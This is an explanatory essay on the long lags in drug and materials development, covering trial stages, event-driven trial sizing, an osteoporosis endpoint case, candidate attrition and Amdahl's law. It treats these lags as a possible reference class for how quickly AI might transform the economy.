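# Regulatory approval and physical testing as causes of long lags in drugs and materials, and whether AI shares them

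## From discovery to use: the stages a drug or a new material passes through

A drug usually takes ten to fifteen years to get from early research to patients, and a material usually takes ten to twenty years, sometimes longer, to get from the laboratory into products. A lag is the time between the discovery or first demonstration of something and its ordinary use. During a long lag, patients go without treatment, and companies use up years of patent protection before they can sell anything.

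Drugs and materials both pass through a series of stages between the first laboratory finding and a product that people can buy. Much of the lag arises because most of these stages depend on the results of the one before.

### How a drug reaches patients

Drug research often starts with a target, a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might act on. The target of ivacaftor, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, is CFTR, a protein that lets chloride through cell membranes. Understanding a target well enough to use it is slow work. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) measured this work by counting publications on the targets of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014. By this measure, research on CFTR began to grow rapidly in 1976, when geneticists were still doing early studies of how cystic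 fibrosis runs in families. Researchers discovered the protein itself in the mid-1980s, and the FDA approved ivacaftor in 2012.

Once researchers have a target, they screen compounds for any that act on it, improve the promising ones and choose a single candidate. They then test the candidate in the laboratory and in animals, mainly to check its safety. In the United States, the company next applies to the FDA for permission to test it in people. The FDA bases its decision on the animal results and the trial plans, as the Congressional Budget Office (2025) explains in *How Changes to Funding for the NIH…*, a letter to members of Congress.

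Human trials come in three phases. Phase I tests mainly safety and dose, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III tests for benefit in large confirmatory trials. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* gives the usual numbers as up to 100 people in Phase I, 100 to 500 in Phase II and thousands in Phase III. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) found an average of only 630 people in a single Phase III trial, but companies ran about three such trials per drug.

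Before each phase, the company decides whether to continue by weighing the revenue it expects against the remaining cost. It must complete Phase I before it can consider Phase II, and Phase II before it can consider Phase III. *CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams, 2025) includes this sequence in the budget office's simulation of the industry. *Trained Immunity* (van Puffelen, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a guide for immunologists new to drug development, describes a pipeline in which the company also meets regulators during the trials, after Phase II has identified a dose, and commits to Phase III only after that meeting.

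When the trials are over, the company submits all its data for review. The Swiss law firm Walder Wyss reports in *Swissmedic* (2026) that median review times in 2025 were 266 days at the FDA, 392 at Switzerland's Swissmedic and 420 at the European Medicines Agency. The FDA sometimes requires the company to do additional studies before it will approve a drug, according to Biotility, a biotechnology training programme at the University of Florida.

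Approval allows a company to sell a drug, but many patients get it only when an insurer or health service agrees to pay. That took a median of 5.8 months after approval in Switzerland, 9.2 in the United States and 17.7 in England, according to research that Drugs.com covered in *Time From Drug Approval to Reimbursement Longer in U.S. Than Some European Countries*. This wait is a small part of the time from the first human test to reimbursement. Hediger and colleagues tracked that time for 519 drugs that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2024, and found that trials took the largest share of it in the United States, France, Germany and Switzerland, according to AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026).

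*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* uses estimates by Paul and colleagues for the length of each stage: 4.5 years for discovery, 1 year for preclinical testing, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years for the three phases of clinical trials, and 1.5 years from submission to launch. These add up to 13.5 years, though the total is usually given as 14.

### Where the ten to fifteen years begin

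Authors often say how long a drug takes to develop without saying what they are counting. *Bridging biology and technology* specifies its range, giving ten to fifteen years from early studies of the target or the disease pathway to final approval. Other starting points give very different numbers. McNamee and colleagues cite counts by Cockburn and Henderson and by Eder and colleagues that begin with a landmark publication. Many industry figures begin much later, with the first human test, including one in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *The Drug Development Continuum, Preclinical to Market Access*.

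| Count starts | Count ends | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications on the target begin to grow exponentially | FDA approval | 36 (median) | McNamee and colleagues |
| Key enabling discovery | Market introduction | 25 (average) | Cockburn and Henderson, cited by McNamee and colleagues |
| Publication identifying the target or a lead compound | FDA approval of a first-in-class drug | 22 (median) | Eder and colleagues, cited by McNamee and colleagues |
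| Discovery research | Launch | About 14 (average) | *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* |
| Preclinical tests | FDA approval | 9.8 (sum of stages) | Sertkaya and colleagues |
| First human test | Reimbursement in the US | 9.3 (median) | AJMC |
| First human test | Regulatory approval | 10.5 (average) | RAPS |
| First human test | FDA approval | 8 (median) | McNamee and colleagues |
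| First human test | FDA approval | 7.2 (sum of stages) | Sertkaya and colleagues |

Within the drug industry, the longest count of the years from discovery to use is five times the shortest. A deliberate project to make a drug takes roughly ten to fifteen years, but that figure leaves out most of the open-ended biological research that made the project possible.

The last three rows give different totals even though they share the same start and end. The samples differ, and part of the gap may arise because the RAPS total adds up the average length of each phase, while companies often start one phase before the last has finished. In the data of Sertkaya and colleagues, the full lengths of the three phases and the review add up to 9.7 years, but only 7.2 years pass between the start of Phase I and approval.

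### How a material reaches products

New materials follow a less fixed path than drugs. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), the White House paper that launched a US programme to bring new materials into use faster, divides the path into seven stages: discovery, development, property optimisation, systems design and integration, certification, manufacturing, and deployment.

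Suppose a laboratory makes a small sample of a new alloy for bolts and finds it stronger than anything engineers now use. The developers then need a process that gives the same strength every time, because the way a factory treats a metal can change its internal structure. The Council gives the example of bolts, where a change in strength during manufacture could be disastrous. The next stage is qualification, which means showing by test that the material, made by a fixed process, reliably has the properties a design needs. Engineers design the bolt into a machine, and if the machine is an aircraft, an authority has to certify that the aircraft meets the safety rules. The manufacturer also has to move from laboratory quantities to steady, affordable production, which engineers call scale-up.

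Someone must then choose to use the alloy. Adoption could stall, the Council observed in 2011, because a designer looking for certain properties might not know that a suitable material already existed, and there was no standard way to search for one. Different teams, sometimes at different institutions, handled the seven stages and gave each other little feedback. The Council hoped that shared data and better simulation would let some of the work overlap, but it still described the later stages as "necessarily linear", since nobody can certify a system before it is designed.

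The Council estimated that new classes of materials take about 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. Its example is the lithium-ion battery, which went from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s. This example does not quite fit the range, because it covers the time to wide use instead of first use. The lag also depends on the market. The battery took some 20 years to become widely used in portable electronics, but carmakers had still not fully adopted it in 2011, about 35 years after the concept.

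Later sources extend the figure but add little evidence. The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) gives 10 to 20 years "or more" from research results to real-world applications, notes that the time varies with the field and with regulation, and cites the same battery as an example. Drexel University Libraries' *Materials Genome Initiative* (2015) gives 20 years or more from initial discovery to market. None of these estimates comes with a dataset like the ones behind the drug figures, so the range for materials is best read as a rule of thumb from experienced people.

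The programme aimed to cut the lag by at least half. Fourteen years later, in *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, Friedersdorf and Warren (2025) still called the move from laboratory to factory "typically too slow". They also cited successes, such as new alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for the US Mint's coins, which developers produced in a fraction of the traditional time. The gains came mostly where theory and software were already mature, or where the new material was close to a known one. Elsewhere, a shortage of experimental data held the work back.

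### Five causes of delay

The hardest cause to remove is the wait for outcomes. If a drug is supposed to prolong life, its trial has to run until the researchers can tell whether patients live longer. Materials also take time to age. A good enough simulation could replace some of the waiting, but the National Science and Technology Council noted in 2011 that researchers could not use their measurements of atomic vibrations over picoseconds to predict how a material would wear down over years.

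Failed candidates add to the delay because developers usually learn of a failure late. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that, among 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, only 14.3% of the candidates that entered Phase I led to an approved drug. When a candidate fails in Phase III, its developer has already spent years on Phases I and II, and patients are still waiting for a drug that works.

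Regulators cause delay by requiring evidence and by reviewing it. The review time is easy to measure, but the delay caused by the requirement is much harder to estimate because it depends on which trials companies would have run anyway to satisfy themselves, doctors and insurers.

Qualification is the closest equivalent to clinical trials for materials. Customers as well as authorities may require it, and the results hold only for the process that made the test pieces, so a manufacturer that changes the process may have to repeat some of the tests. Scale-up is a separate problem, because a method that makes a few grams of excellent material can produce poor or overly expensive material when it has to make tonnes. The developers may not find this out until someone builds the larger plant.

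Regulatory approval and physical testing overlap as causes of delay. A long Phase III trial involves waiting for outcomes, and regulators usually require the trial. Dropping the requirement would save all of that time only if nobody else wanted the results.

### The arithmetic of serial stages

When stages follow one another, their lengths add up, so speeding up one stage helps only in proportion to its share of the total. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the point about programs that can use extra processors for only part of their work. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

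1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that discovery takes 5 years and testing takes 10, so that *p* is one third. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5, a speed-up of about 1.4. Making it instant cuts the total to 10 years, a speed-up of 1.5, and no improvement in discovery alone can do better than that.

The estimates by Paul and colleagues happen to give the same maximum speed-up, 1.5, because removing the 4.5 years of discovery would cut the total from 13.5 years to 9. Removing the whole period from submission to launch would give a speed-up of only about 1.1.

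But the maximum speedup from faster research depends on where the count starts. In the data of McNamee and colleagues, a median of 28 of the 36 years pass before the first clinical trial. If research were instant, the full process would be about 4.5 times faster, even if the trials took as long as they do now.

The formula also assumes that speeding up one stage does not affect the others, which may be wrong. Better discovery could supply candidates that fail less often, which would save time in testing. The formula also does not limit the number of new drugs. If laboratories found twice as many good candidates, and there were enough money and patients for twice as many trials, the number of new drugs per year would eventually rise, even though each one would take as long as before.

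A cut to early research can take many years to have its full effect on the number of new drugs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated what would happen if the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, permanently cut its support for outside preclinical research by 10%. The number of candidates ready for Phase I would eventually fall by 4.5%, but the full drop would take 12 years, and the candidates that succeeded in trials would then take about seven years to reach approval. The estimated loss is 1 new drug in the first decade, 9 in the second and 20 in the third, compared with a normal rate of about 44 new drugs a year.

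### The forecasting argument

Lags like these also come up in debates about how soon artificial intelligence will transform the economy. Forecasters often judge a new case by a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar. The argument from drugs and materials is that past technologies took decades to mature, even when the first laboratory result was sound and many people wanted the product, and that AI, as a new technology, must also get from demonstration to ordinary use. On this argument, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may also take decades.

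## Why clinical trials take most of a decade

Clinical development, meaning the trials and the gaps between them, takes up most of the years between a drug's first test in humans and its arrival with patients. Some of that time passes because diseases progress slowly. Companies spend the rest recruiting patients, signing contracts with hospitals and deciding what to do next. In the forecasting argument, all the years a drug takes to reach patients count as a single block of time.

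### Measuring the time in trials

The fullest recent measurement, published by Hediger and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* in July 2026, found that trials take the largest share of the time before reimbursement. The researchers used regulators' databases to split each drug's path into three parts: clinical development, from the first human test to the application for approval; regulatory review, from application to approval; and reimbursement review, from approval to a decision on coverage. They calculated medians with the Kaplan-Meier method, which can include drugs still waiting for a decision when a study ends. AJMC reports the results in years from first human test to reimbursement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

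| Country | Drugs | Median, whole period | Approvals from January 2014 to August 2017 | Approvals from May 2021 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 519 | 9.3 (9.0–9.8) | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| France | 412 | 11.1 (10.2–12.0) | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Germany | 412 | 8.9 (8.3–9.5) | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Switzerland | 395 | 9.8 (9.6–10.5) | 9.4 | 10.1 |

France and Germany both rely on the European Medicines Agency's approvals, so the 2.2-year difference between them must come almost entirely from reimbursement. Comparisons with the United States and Switzerland are less exact because the sets of drugs differ. The American data also count a drug as reimbursed when a Medicare plan covers it, which may not match what private insurers cover.

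Total times hardly changed over a decade in which regulators and companies were trying to shorten them. The researchers found "only minimal variation over time" (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets*). The American median rose slightly, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap so much that the rise could be chance.

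IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers and sells data about them, measures the time from first human test to approval. The median was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching the previous peak in 2022, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials. Because the median rose by more than a year between 2024 and 2025, it probably depends a good deal on which drugs happen to be approved each year. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

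A second IQVIA count, in *Accelerating Drug Development* by Smith, Hart and colleagues, gives a lower number. For drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, the median time from the start of the first Phase I trial to the first approval anywhere in the world was about 8 years. Immunology drugs took 9.2 years and drugs for infections 7.6. Times varied much more within a field than between fields. A quarter of cancer drugs took less than 5.7 years, and another quarter took more than 11.8.

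### What happens during a trial

A trial begins with start-up, when each hospital must get approval for the study and a contract with the sponsor before it can enrol anyone. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* measured this for nine large heart trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The median hospital took 143 days to complete its contract and 132 to get its approvals. Much of this work overlapped, so the median hospital was ready to enrol after 171 days. Another 66 days passed before the first participant joined. Start-up took a median of 255 days in total, but the fastest tenth of hospitals took only 106. One slow hospital does not hold up the others, but slow start-up does delay a sponsor that needs hundreds of hospitals.

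Enrolment comes next, and its length depends on how many patients the trial needs, how many hospitals take part and how quickly each one recruits. Applied Clinical Trials reported a median of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* found a longer median of 26.2 months in another sample, where about a fifth of the trials needed more than four years.

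The rise in 2025 reflects a larger share of cancer trials among those that finished enrolling, not worse work by recruiters. Cancer trials filled a little faster than the year before, but they still fill much more slowly than other trials (IQVIA, *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth*, 2026; IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). Over a longer period, though, trials do seem to have slowed. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* covers 5,672 company-sponsored Phase III trials, and their median duration rose throughout the period with no significant change in the number of participants.

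FAITH, a surgical trial on hip fractures, suggests that management affects how quickly trials enrol patients. It ran in three countries, and the Dutch hospitals shared a central coordinator. *Central coordination as an alternative for local coordination* found that Dutch hospitals started a median of 41 days after ethics approval, against 232 days in Canada. They then enrolled 1.03 patients a month each, compared with 0.31 in the United States and 0.14 in Canada, even though hospitals in all three countries saw similar numbers of patients. The countries differ in other ways too, and this was not a drug trial, but biology can hardly explain a sevenfold difference in recruitment with the same protocol and the same injury.

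Follow-up in a clinical trial can last much longer than treatment. *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma* describes the plan for a small cancer trial in Lebanon and Jordan with 44 patients. Treatment takes 16 weeks. The organisers allowed 18 months for enrolment, and after surgery they follow each patient for three years to see whether the cancer returns, a wait that extra effort can't shorten.

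Analysis is short by comparison, taking seven months in the same plan. The database is locked two months after the last patient's last visit, and nobody may change the data after that. The main statistics take two more months and the final report another three.

The gaps between one trial and the next, which the industry calls white space, also add time. They totaled 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, and they grew by three months in 2025, to roughly 20 months, or a sixth of the ten years. Some of this is unavoidable, since a company has to study its Phase II results before it can design Phase III. The IQVIA executive blames much of the rest on late decisions about which drugs to fund and on teams that are not ready when the decision comes. IQVIA sells services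 meant to fix these problems, but there is some support for its diagnosis, because the gaps shrank by almost half between 2022 and 2024 and human biology did not change in that time. Aitken (2024), in *Evolution of drug development*, found that the gaps had lengthened earlier, between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, while the trials themselves got shorter.

Every phase repeats these steps. From 2011 to 2020, Phase I averaged 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6, Phase III 3.3 and regulatory review 1.3, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

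### Waiting for events

Many large trials run until enough participants have suffered the event that the drug is supposed to prevent, such as a heart attack, a fracture or death, so they have no fixed length. Statisticians call these trials event-driven and use a short formula to calculate how many events they need.

The formula uses the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events among people who take the drug divided by the rate among people who do not. A hazard ratio of 0.70 means that the drug cuts the rate by 30%. For a trial with two groups of equal size,

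events = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln HR)²

Here *z*₁ depends on the risk of a false positive the researchers will accept, and *z*₂ on the chance they want of detecting a drug that works. With the usual 5% two-sided significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96. With 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size, *z*₂ is 1.28.

When a trial has recorded *d* events, split about evenly between the groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is close to 2/√*d*. For the trial to have the power the researchers want, the true effect, ln HR, has to be *z*₁ + *z*₂ standard errors from zero. Setting the absolute value of ln HR equal to 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√*d* and solving for *d* gives the formula.

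For a hazard ratio of 0.70, the numerator is 42.03 and the denominator is 0.127, so the trial needs 331 events. The formula does not include the number of participants. Researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the drug works from a trial with 10,000 people and three events.

The more participants a trial has, the faster the events occur. If 1% of participants have an event each year, 10,000 people produce about 100 events a year, and 331 events take 3.3 years if everybody joins on the first day. If enrolment takes two years at a steady pace, the average participant joins after one year, so the trial lasts 4.3 years. It lasts longer still if 1% is the rate without the drug, because a drug that works prevents some of the events the researchers are waiting for.

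Trials of stronger drugs can finish much sooner because they need fewer events. A trial needs only 88 events if the drug halves the event rate, but 845 if the drug cuts it by 20%. Trials also finish sooner when patients are at higher risk. If 10% of patients had an event each year, 10,000 people would produce 331 events in about four months. Sponsors therefore like to recruit high-risk patients, but such patients are harder to find, so enrolment may take longer.

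A sponsor can also shorten a trial by spending more to enroll more people, up to a point. The trial in the example needs about 33,000 person-years of observation, which 20,000 people would supply in half the time that 10,000 would. But each person would then be observed for half as long. If a drug takes two years to start working, or three years to cause harm, the shorter trial could miss the effect, and adding participants would not show what happens to people in the third year.

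### Osteoporosis

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, shows how much the wait for events can matter when the other conditions for success are good. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of women after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives a Phase III success rate of 83.7% for osteoporosis drugs, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. There are also many potential patients, with more than 10 million people affected in the United States.

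Few companies are working on new osteoporosis drugs, and only two candidates are in the later stages of testing. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs more than $500 million, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study from IFP, a Washington think tank. Merck's odanacatib programme lasted 12 years and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug worked, but a later safety analysis showed an increased risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it after spending about $1.6 billion in today's money.

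Existing treatments have also made new trials harder. Mary Bouxsein, a professor of orthopaedic surgery at Harvard, noted in 2008 that partly effective treatments were raising the standard of evidence for new ones. By the formula above, a trial needs two and a half times as many fractures to detect a 20% improvement over an existing drug as it does to detect a 30% improvement over a placebo.

Trials can be shorter if they measure something that changes sooner. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, and a surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign used in its place. Bone density is a possible surrogate for fractures, because weak bones generally have low density and doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s. But fluoride changed the chemistry of bone, making it denser and more brittle. In a pivotal trial it raised patients' bone density without reducing their fractures, and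 regulators trusted bone density much less after that.

In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics started the SABRE project to find out whether bone density predicts fractures for the drugs that doctors now use, which act on the cells that break down and build bone. Nearly every osteoporosis trial had already recorded both density and fractures, so the team needed no new patients, but the data belonged to many companies and research groups. Some datasets had changed hands in mergers, and every data transfer needed its own legal agreement. The team had about $2 million in total and worked on the project alongside teaching and other research.

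Collecting and analysing the data took until 2018. For most types of fracture, differences in at least one measure of density accounted for more than 65% of the differences in fracture risk between trials, a level researchers often call strong. SABRE sent the FDA its first formal letter that year. In 2024 the agency promised a decision by January 2025, but the decision came on 19 December 2025. By then the evidence covered 52 trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. About five of the 12 years were spent collecting and analysing existing data, and about seven on the regulatory process.

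Trials that measure bone density instead of fractures will save time, but less than some people hoped. IFP expected them to need 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. The measure that the FDA (2025) accepted is the change in hip density after 24 months, so a trial that uses it needs at least two years of follow-up. The FDA puts traditional fracture trials at two to five years. Much of the gain will therefore come from enrolling hundreds of people instead of thousands, which is quicker and might cut the cost to under $100 million. But a trial of 1,000 people would probably have missed the strokes that ended odanacatib's development.

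### Slow diseases attract less research

Long trials delay the drugs that companies test and discourage companies from testing others. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies this in cancer, where the length of a trial depends heavily on how long patients live. It compares two prostate cancer trials that appeared in the same journal in 2011. The first tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years in all. The second tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A company paid for the shorter trial, and the US government paid for the longer one.

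The same pattern appears across all the cancer trials in a national registry from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across types and stages of cancer, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

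Budish and colleagues used leukaemias and other blood cancers to test whether early cancers have fewer trials because they are harder to treat with drugs or offer less to discover. The FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar measures as surrogate endpoints for blood cancers. If science or demand explained the pattern, longer survival should go with fewer trials in blood cancers too, but it does not. After allowing for survival, blood cancers also had 112% more trials than other cancers.

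The main weakness of this comparison is that blood cancers differ from solid tumours in many ways. The economists have a decent answer, which is that blood cancers attracted more research only where the surrogate shortened the trial. Where patients die quickly, a surrogate saves little time, and in those groups blood cancers and other cancers had similar amounts of research. From the comparison, the economists roughly estimate that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

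Companies have two reasons to avoid slow projects. A patent usually runs for 20 years from filing, and firms tend to file when they discover a compound, so each year of trials leaves one less year of protected sales. Managers may also be too impatient to wait for distant profits. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that long patient survival reduces the number of privately funded trials more than publicly funded ones. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

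Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost an estimated 890,000 years of life because of longer waits to bring treatments to market. The estimate assumes that, with equally short trials, treatment of other cancers would have improved as much as treatment of blood cancers did, so it is best taken as a rough indication. It still points to a loss that measures of the lag miss entirely, because they include only drugs that were developed.

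### Biology and organisation

A rough calculation from IQVIA's numbers suggests that gaps between trials and patient enrolment, which better organisation could shorten, take up more than half of the ten years. The gaps take about 20 months. If each of three successive trials took the median 16.3 months to enrol, enrolment would add another 49, for a total of 69 months out of 120. The calculation is crude because the median mixes trials from different phases. Eliminating enrolment time would also save less than 49 months, since the first patients are already on treatment while the last ones are still joining. For rare diseases, the small number of patients limits recruitment however well a trial is managed.

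The fastest programmes suggest how quickly trials can go when both kinds of waiting are short. Sotorasib, Amgen's drug for lung cancers with a particular mutation, went from its first human test to approval in about 2.8 years. Amgen started Phase II almost immediately after Phase I. The endpoint was whether tumours shrank, which doctors can see within months, and they shrank in about 36% of patients. The FDA approved the drug on this evidence and let Amgen do some of the required testing after launch. Smith and colleagues chose cases like this for their speed and warn that other companies may not be able to copy them. Even in cancer, only about a tenth of successful drugs take less than 4.9 years.

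An osteoporosis company could copy Amgen's planning but not its endpoint. Even with no gaps in its schedule and 10,000 volunteers ready on the first day, it would wait more than three years for enough fractures to occur, or two years for a change in bone density that the FDA would accept. Biology determines how long each endpoint takes to appear, but people decide which endpoint a trial must use, and changing that decision for bone density took 12 years.

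## How failed candidates lengthen the path to a working drug

The timeline of an approved drug leaves out the drugs that failed before it. Suppose a company starts testing a drug for a disease in 2000 and gives up in 2008. It then starts testing a second drug for the same disease, which regulators approve in 2018. The second drug's recorded development time is ten years, but patients waited 18 years from the start of testing on the first. The loss of candidates, which the industry calls attrition, therefore has to be counted separately.

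### How many candidates fail

Citeline, a company that sells data on drug development, publishes success rates for each phase of trials. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, used its records of 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme here means one drug tested for one disease. Of the programmes in Phase I, 47.3% moved on to Phase II. The success rate was 28.0% in Phase II and 55.0% in Phase III, and regulators eventually approved 91.8% of the drugs that companies submitted. Multiplying these rates gives the likelihood of approval, which is the chance that a programme entering Phase I ends in an approved drug:

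0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

About one drug programme in 15 succeeds. Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is often the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. The success rate at the last step, regulatory review, is high partly because companies have already dropped most of the drugs that regulators would reject.

The odds vary widely by disease, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disorder drugs. Cancer drugs, which make up a growing share of all programmes, are near the bottom at 4.7%.

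Earlier counts from the same database gave 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The Phase I success rate changed most, falling from above 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Chancellor attributes this to companies now looking for early signs of benefit in Phase I and stopping weak drugs sooner, which would waste less time. But success rates in Phases II and III fell too, and they should have risen if companies were only catching the same failures earlier.

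Norstella, Citeline's parent company, concedes in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* that earlier stopping doesn't fully explain the drop in success rates. It also cites harder diseases and crowded markets, where companies abandon drugs that might work but would not earn enough. The decline may not be permanent, since Aitken found a small recovery in 2023.

### Why the estimates differ

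Published success rates range from under 7% to more than 20%, and much of the spread comes from how researchers count. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, applied two methods to the same company-sponsored trials between 2000 and 2015. The usual method, which they call phase-by-phase, uses recorded moves from one phase to the next to calculate a rate for each phase, then multiplies those rates. This gave a success rate of 6.9%. Their own path-by-path method, which follows each programme from start to finish, gave 13.8%.

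The path-by-path and phase-by-phase methods treat missing records differently. Suppose a database has a Phase I trial and a Phase III trial for the same drug and disease, but nothing in between. Wong and colleagues assumed that a Phase II trial took place and succeeded, while the phase-by-phase method leaves that success out. Counting these assumed successes raised the Phase II success rate from 38.2% to 58.3%. Citeline's 6.7% may be too low for a similar reason. The path-by-path figure could also be too high, because a drug that failed in an unrecorded early trial never enters the calculation.

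Success rates also depend on whether researchers count each drug once or count it separately for each disease it is tested against. Companies often try one cancer drug against many cancers, and most of those attempts fail. When Wong and colleagues counted only the lead indication, the main disease a company is developing a drug to treat, the success rate for cancer rose from 3.4% to 11.4%, and the rate for all diseases rose to 21.6%.

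Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each drug once, however many diseases it was tested for, and counted only its first approval. Their 14.3% approval rate is the average of 18 companies' rates, which ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Pooling the companies gives 274 approvals for 2,092 drugs, or 13.1%. Despite its low rate, AbbVie earned nearly $200 billion from one drug, Humira, which is approved for many diseases.

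The longest record of failure rates is in *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 25 publications covering periods between 1963 and 2017. The average failure rate was 89.7% in the 1960s, fell to 79.5% in the 1980s and rose to 90.8% in the 2010s. The early figures come from small surveys, often of fewer than 100 drugs, and the review gives small and large studies equal weight, so the dip in the 1980s may not reflect a real change. The recent estimates are more reliable and show no improvement on the 1960s.

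| Source | Period | What counts as one attempt | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | One drug for one disease | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues, phase-by-phase | 2000–2015 | One drug for one disease | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, path-by-path | 2000–2015 | One drug for one disease | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues, path-by-path | 2000–2015 | One drug for its lead disease | 21.6% |
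| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | One drug from a large company | 14.3% |
| Filipova and colleagues | 2010s | Varies between studies | 9.2% |

The rates per disease are more useful to someone waiting for a treatment, because an approval for psoriasis does not help a patient with lung cancer, even if a company tested the same drug for both.

### From success rates to years

Success rates and trial lengths together show how much work goes into one approval. The average lengths given earlier were 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for review. Every programme goes through Phase I, but with Citeline's rates only 47.3% reach Phase II, 13.2% reach Phase III and 7.3% reach review. The average programme therefore lasts

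2.3 + (0.473 × 3.6) + (0.132 × 3.3) + (0.073 × 1.3) ≈ 4.5 years.

Since it takes about 15 programmes to produce one approval, each approval uses about 68 programme-years.

| Stage | Programmes entering, per approval | Length in years | Programme-years per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 15.0 | 2.3 | 34.4 |
| Phase II | 7.1 | 3.6 | 25.5 |
| Phase III | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Review | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
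| Total | | 10.5 | 67.8 |

The successful drug accounts for only 10.5 of the 68 years, and failed candidates account for the other 57. Most of the total time is spent in the early phases because so many more programmes enter them than reach Phase III, even though a Phase III trial is much larger.

Developers of AI-designed drugs hope to double the success rate in Phase II, which would cut the total from 68 programme-years to 38. Halving the length of Phase III would save only about three programme-years. Instant review would save 1.4 programme-years, although it would also bring each successful drug to patients 1.3 years sooner.

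If a company tested one candidate at a time and started the next only after the last had failed, it would wait 68 years on average for an approval. In practice, companies run many programmes at once. If each has a probability *p* of success and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each programme has a probability *p* = 0.067 of approval, 15 simultaneous programmes have a 65% chance of producing at least one approval, and it takes 34 to reach 90%. The wait is about 10.5 years, instead of 68 when programmes run one after another. But 34 programmes use about 154 programme-years, so saving this time requires a lot of money and many patients.

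These figures are rough because they combine trial lengths and success rates from slightly different periods and do not distinguish between diseases. They leave out gaps between trials and candidates that fail before Phase I. They are also based on the assumption that failed trials last as long as successful ones, when many stop early. With the path-by-path success rate of 13.8%, 16 programmes would be enough for a 90% chance. Assuming that programmes succeed or fail independently could cause a much bigger error than any of these.

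### When every candidate rests on the same idea

Most new drugs depend on a hypothesis that acting on a certain target will help with a certain disease. If the hypothesis is wrong, every drug that relies on it will fail, however well designed it is.

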